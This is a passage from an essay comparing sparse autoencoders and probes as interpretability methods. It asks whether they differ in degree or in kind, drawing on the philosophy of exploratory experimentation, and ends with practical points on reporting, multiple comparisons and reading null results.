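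These examples show that researchers can increase supervision in small steps, but small steps can still lead to a sudden change. Suppose we take the SAE with 50 labelled latents and remove its 4,000 free latents one at a time. The SAE can return an unnamed concept until we remove the last free latent.

### The case for a difference in kind

Peng and colleagues use the distinction between concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs to explain why SAEs do well in some studies and badly in others. In the studies with poor results, the researchers started with a concept and tried to detect it in text or make a model write about it. One such study tested 500 concepts, and four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE did. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation.

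In the successful studies, researchers asked which concepts a model was using. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, latents were active for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", the word that would end the line. This suggested that the model was planning ahead, and interventions supported that explanation. A researcher using a probe to find this would have had to guess that the model might represent "rabbit" at the end of the first line.

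Errors also have different consequences in the two kinds of study. A latent that misses a third of the relevant texts is a poor detector, but it can still suggest a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks. A researcher can then test the hypothesis without the latent by labeling new headlines for protests.

Smith and colleagues' work on harmful prompts at Google DeepMind fits this pattern. Their SAEs were worse detectors than ordinary probes, but helped them notice misleading correlations in their dataset. They say they could plausibly have found these correlations by other means.

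The distinction is less sharp than it looks, because Peng and colleagues define an unknown concept as one that the researcher can't specify as the answer to their question. A researcher may understand surprise, for example, without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks. Researchers can therefore also use probes to discover unknown concepts. They could train probes for 500 familiar concepts, including surprise, test which one best predicts clicks, and find that it is surprise. Researchers can likewise use an SAE latent to detect a concept they already have in mind.

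The distinction therefore applies mainly to how researchers use a method. The 500 probes can't return a 501st concept. Peng and colleagues don't claim the division is absolute either, and they leave open the possibility that SAEs will become useful for known concepts.

Marks describes a type of problem that fits neither category. A model might have learned to tell people what it believes is correct, or what they believe is correct. Both possibilities produce the same answers whenever people are right, so it may be hard to collect examples that separate them. A researcher then knows which concept to look for but has no labels to train a probe on. Marks thinks that most of interpretability's value lies in cases like this, and that only about 35% comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put enough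 effort into creating the right data.

### Experiments without a hypothesis to test

Philosophers of science have studied a similar question about experiments. Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, argued that some experiments are exploratory, meaning no specific theory drives them. Scientists typically run them when they have no theory of the subject, or even no concepts for describing it.

Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, compared two ways of studying genes in yeast. In the early 1980s, Lynna Hereford and colleagues studied histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. They knew that the amount of histone in a cell changes as the cell prepares to divide, and they wanted to know whether changes in the amount of histone mRNA, which carries the instructions for making the protein, were the cause. They measured the mRNA with a Northern blot, which detects one or two kinds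 of mRNA at a time. Over two decades, experiments like theirs identified about 100 genes whose activity varies with the cell cycle.

In 1998, Paul Spellman and colleagues looked for yeast genes whose mRNA levels vary with the cell cycle, without a hypothesis about any particular gene. They used DNA microarrays, glass slides that measure thousands of kinds of mRNA at once, to collect about 400,000 measurements covering nearly every yeast gene. They found about 800 genes that varied with the cycle.

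Franklin thinks the microarray study still relied on theory. Spellman's team knew a lot about cells and genes, and this knowledge, which Franklin calls the theoretical background, told them what was worth measuring. They lacked a local theory, a set of expectations about the particular objects they were measuring, like the ones Hereford had about histones. Franklin explains the shift to exploratory work by efficiency. A scientist needs a good reason to choose one gene over another when each measurement takes a day, but the choice matters much less when a single experiment measures them all.

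SAEs fit this description fairly well. The assumptions of linearity and sparsity belong to the theoretical background, while the claim that "this model has a direction for refusal" is a local theory. An SAE can also examine thousands of candidate concepts at once, much as a microarray does with genes.

But microarrays differ from SAEs in two important ways. First, the slide has a spot for each known gene, so the list of candidates exists before the experiment. In that respect a microarray is more like a large set of probes than an SAE, which has to learn its list. Second, biologists had strong independent evidence that genes exist and knew how to identify them, whereas interpretability researchers haven't agreed on what a feature is. Their situation is closer to the one Steinle described, in which scientists lack even the basic concepts. An SAE's assumptions about form are therefore less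 secure than the background knowledge Spellman's team relied on.

In *Rethinking the Role of Theory in Exploratory Experimentation*, Colaço objects to Franklin's account, arguing that how scientists use a theory matters, not whether it is local. In one of Colaço's examples, researchers applied magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal cortex of patients with depression, using four procedures to look for factors that might make the treatment work better. They chose that region because specific theories linked it to depression, but they weren't trying to test those theories. Colaço calls such claims auxiliary hypotheses because the experiment relies on them. A main hypothesis is one that the experiment is designed to test.

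Colaço's distinction makes it easier to classify studies that use SAEs. Training an SAE on medical text to see which concepts appear is exploratory, even though the researchers expect to find medical concepts. Sparsity is an auxiliary hypothesis in that study, but it was the main hypothesis in the study by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, which used the same type of SAE.

This is also a good reply to the argument from theory-ladenness. In *The Strong and Weak Senses of Theory-Ladenness of Experimentation* (2013), Karaca separates experiments that depend on background theories from experiments whose purpose is to test a theory. Karaca's examples are scattering experiments in particle physics that relied on established theories but weren't designed to test any particular theory. Even if all experiments are theory-laden, it doesn't follow that exploring and testing are the same activity.

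Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to accept something similar. They insist that SAEs depend on theory, but also describe interpretability as fundamentally an unsupervised problem, because researchers don't know in advance what they are missing.

### Is there a common scale?

Claiming that SAEs and probes differ only in degree requires a scale for comparing their assumptions. The argument usually notes that both methods make assumptions and concludes that one just makes more. But the two methods may make different kinds of assumptions, in which case one need not make more than the other.

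A natural measure of how much a method assumes is the set of outcomes it excludes before anyone looks at the data. If method B excludes everything that method A excludes, and something else too, then B assumes more. This fits how philosophers describe exploratory experiments. In a passage that Colaço quotes, Waters says that researchers do these experiments without using a theory to focus on "a limited range of possible findings".

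Consider three methods applied to the same layer of a language model:

- A linear probe looks for a direction that separates the names of days from other words.
- A circle probe looks for a plane in which the seven days lie in order around a circle. It fits a matrix P so that Px is close to (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)) for the activation x of day d, with the days numbered from 0 to 6.
- An SAE learns a dictionary from ordinary text without labels.

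The table shows three things that might be true of the layer, and whether each method could establish them.

| Possible finding | Linear probe | Circle probe | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direction separates the names of days from other words | Yes, with enough examples | No | No |
| The seven days lie in order around a circle | No | Yes | Only if someone groups the latents afterwards |
| The layer distinguishes base64 strings that contain ordinary text | No | No | Yes |

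Each method can establish something that the other two can't, at least without further work. The SAE can't establish the first finding because the absence of a latent doesn't mean that no such direction exists. So none of the three methods excludes strictly more than another, and this scale doesn't rank them.

Some methods can be ordered by how much they exclude. A probe restricted to one neuron excludes more than a probe that can use any direction, because each neuron corresponds to one particular direction. A search for circles excludes more than a search for closed curves of any shape. These differences of degree exist mainly between closely related methods.

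If we counted excluded outcomes instead of comparing the sets, the result would depend on what we counted. Training either a linear probe or an SAE could return any direction in the space, so neither method excludes any directions. The SAE looks far more open if we count concepts, because the probe excludes all but one.

Combining the counts by giving each outcome a weight brings back the difficulty behind the ugly duckling theorem, because no set of weights is neutral. A safety researcher might give more weight to signs of deception, and a linguist to grammar. Each could then calculate a single score for how much a method excludes, but they could rank the same methods differently.

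Unsupervised and hypothesis-driven methods probably differ on several scales. Waters (2007), in *The Nature and Context of Exploratory Experimentation*, suggests that exploratory and theory-driven experiments differ in several dimensions, some of them continuous. Elliott (2007) makes a similar case from research on nanotechnology, classifying exploratory experiments by their aims, the role of theory, and how scientists vary the conditions. Studies of neural networks can differ in how many concepts the researcher fixed in advance, how narrow the assumptions about form are, and whether they test a particular claim. The number of fixed concepts is a matter of degree, since it can be 0, 1 or 500, but a method either can or can't return a concept that isn't on the researcher's list.

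Separate scales also help distinguish between unsupervised or data-driven methods. In *Aspects of Theory-Ladenness in Data-Intensive Science* (2015), Pietsch finds that decision trees and a flexible type of regression need theory to frame the research question but assume little about the causal structure of the phenomenon being studied. SAEs are different, because sparsity and linearity are assumptions about how the network itself is organised. An SAE can therefore assume less than a decision tree about which variables matter, because someone has to supply the tree's variables, but more about how the variables combine.

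Making fewer assumptions isn't always better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites James Bogen's argument that evidence is often more informative when it incorporates scientists' judgements. If a concept does lie on a circle, a method that assumes circles will find it with fewer examples than one that allows any shape. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has a single correct decomposition. In biology, researchers may study organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain, and none of these levels is the only real one. If the same is true of networks, a probe and an SAE could give different but equally good descriptions of the same layer.

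### What each answer changes in practice

A researcher who sees the difference as one of degree will treat and report an SAE's settings, including the site, penalty, dictionary size and training text, as hypotheses. The same standard applies to probes, whose results depend on the labelled examples and on the assumption that one direction is enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that any interpretation of a network holds only at a certain level of precision, and that researchers must choose how to measure that precision. A report that an SAE "explains" a layer should therefore state the level of precision and how it was measured.

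A researcher who sees a difference in kind will pay more attention to how the search was done. Suppose someone tests 16,384 latents to see which ones predict whether a model will refuse a request, using a 5% significance threshold. Even if no latent is related to refusal, about 819 will pass. A single probe for a concept chosen beforehand, if also unrelated to refusal, has only a 5% chance of passing. The report should therefore say how many latents the researcher examined and how they chose the ones they describe. They can then test the best ten on new data, where on average only 0.5 would pass by chance.

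Probes have a similar problem. If activations have 768 entries, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of 769 examples perfectly, including a random one. Its accuracy on the training examples may therefore mean nothing, so the researcher needs to test the probe on examples it wasn't trained on.

Good exploration has methods of its own and is not just careless testing. Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, criticise the usual contrast between exploratory and confirmatory research for relying on a counterintuitive idea of exploration. Steinle identified one exploratory method, which is to vary many conditions systematically and see what stays the same. For an SAE, this means changing the seed, dictionary size, penalty and text. For a probe, it is more useful to vary the examples and the wording of the labels, since these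 determine what the probe is trained to detect.

The choice of method matters most when a search finds nothing. Steinle's *Challenging Established Concepts* (2002) opens with a passage about how experiments become better defined as a field matures, until they can show little more than whether something exists and perhaps how much of it there is. A probe is close to this kind of experiment. If a probe trained on plenty of good examples fails, that is fairly strong evidence that the layer has no single direction for the concept, although the network might represent the concept in another form or elsewhere.

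A missing SAE latent is weaker evidence that a network lacks a feature than a failed probe is. Suppose that when a network has a certain feature, 60% of SAEs learn a latent for it, and that no SAE learns one when the feature is absent. If we start with even odds that the network has the feature, one SAE without the latent lowers the probability only to 29%. If a probe would have found the feature 95% of the time, its failure lowers the probability to about 5%.

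Three SAEs without the latent would lower it to about 6%, but only if their failures were independent. SAEs that differ only in their seed share the same training text, so they will all miss a feature that never appears in it. In that case, we would learn more from one SAE trained on different text than from a hundred with new seeds.

Colaço makes a similar point about exploratory experiments in general. If researchers rely on a theory that links two parts of the brain and then find no connection, the theory might be wrong, they might misunderstand the technique, or their instrument might be inaccurate. A null result shows that at least one of their assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

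Smith and colleagues consider two explanations for why their SAEs did worse than a probe at detecting harmful intent. The model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE is working correctly and the probe has combined many other concepts. Or the SAE may have failed to learn a concept that the model does have. Either way, they count the result as evidence against using SAEs for practical tasks like this one.

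Marks disagrees with part of that conclusion. He argues that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into concepts a person can understand might not produce better classifiers than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers that depend on only a few concepts generalize better to new kinds of data. That hypothesis about classifiers could be false even if every latent in the SAE matched a real feature of the model.
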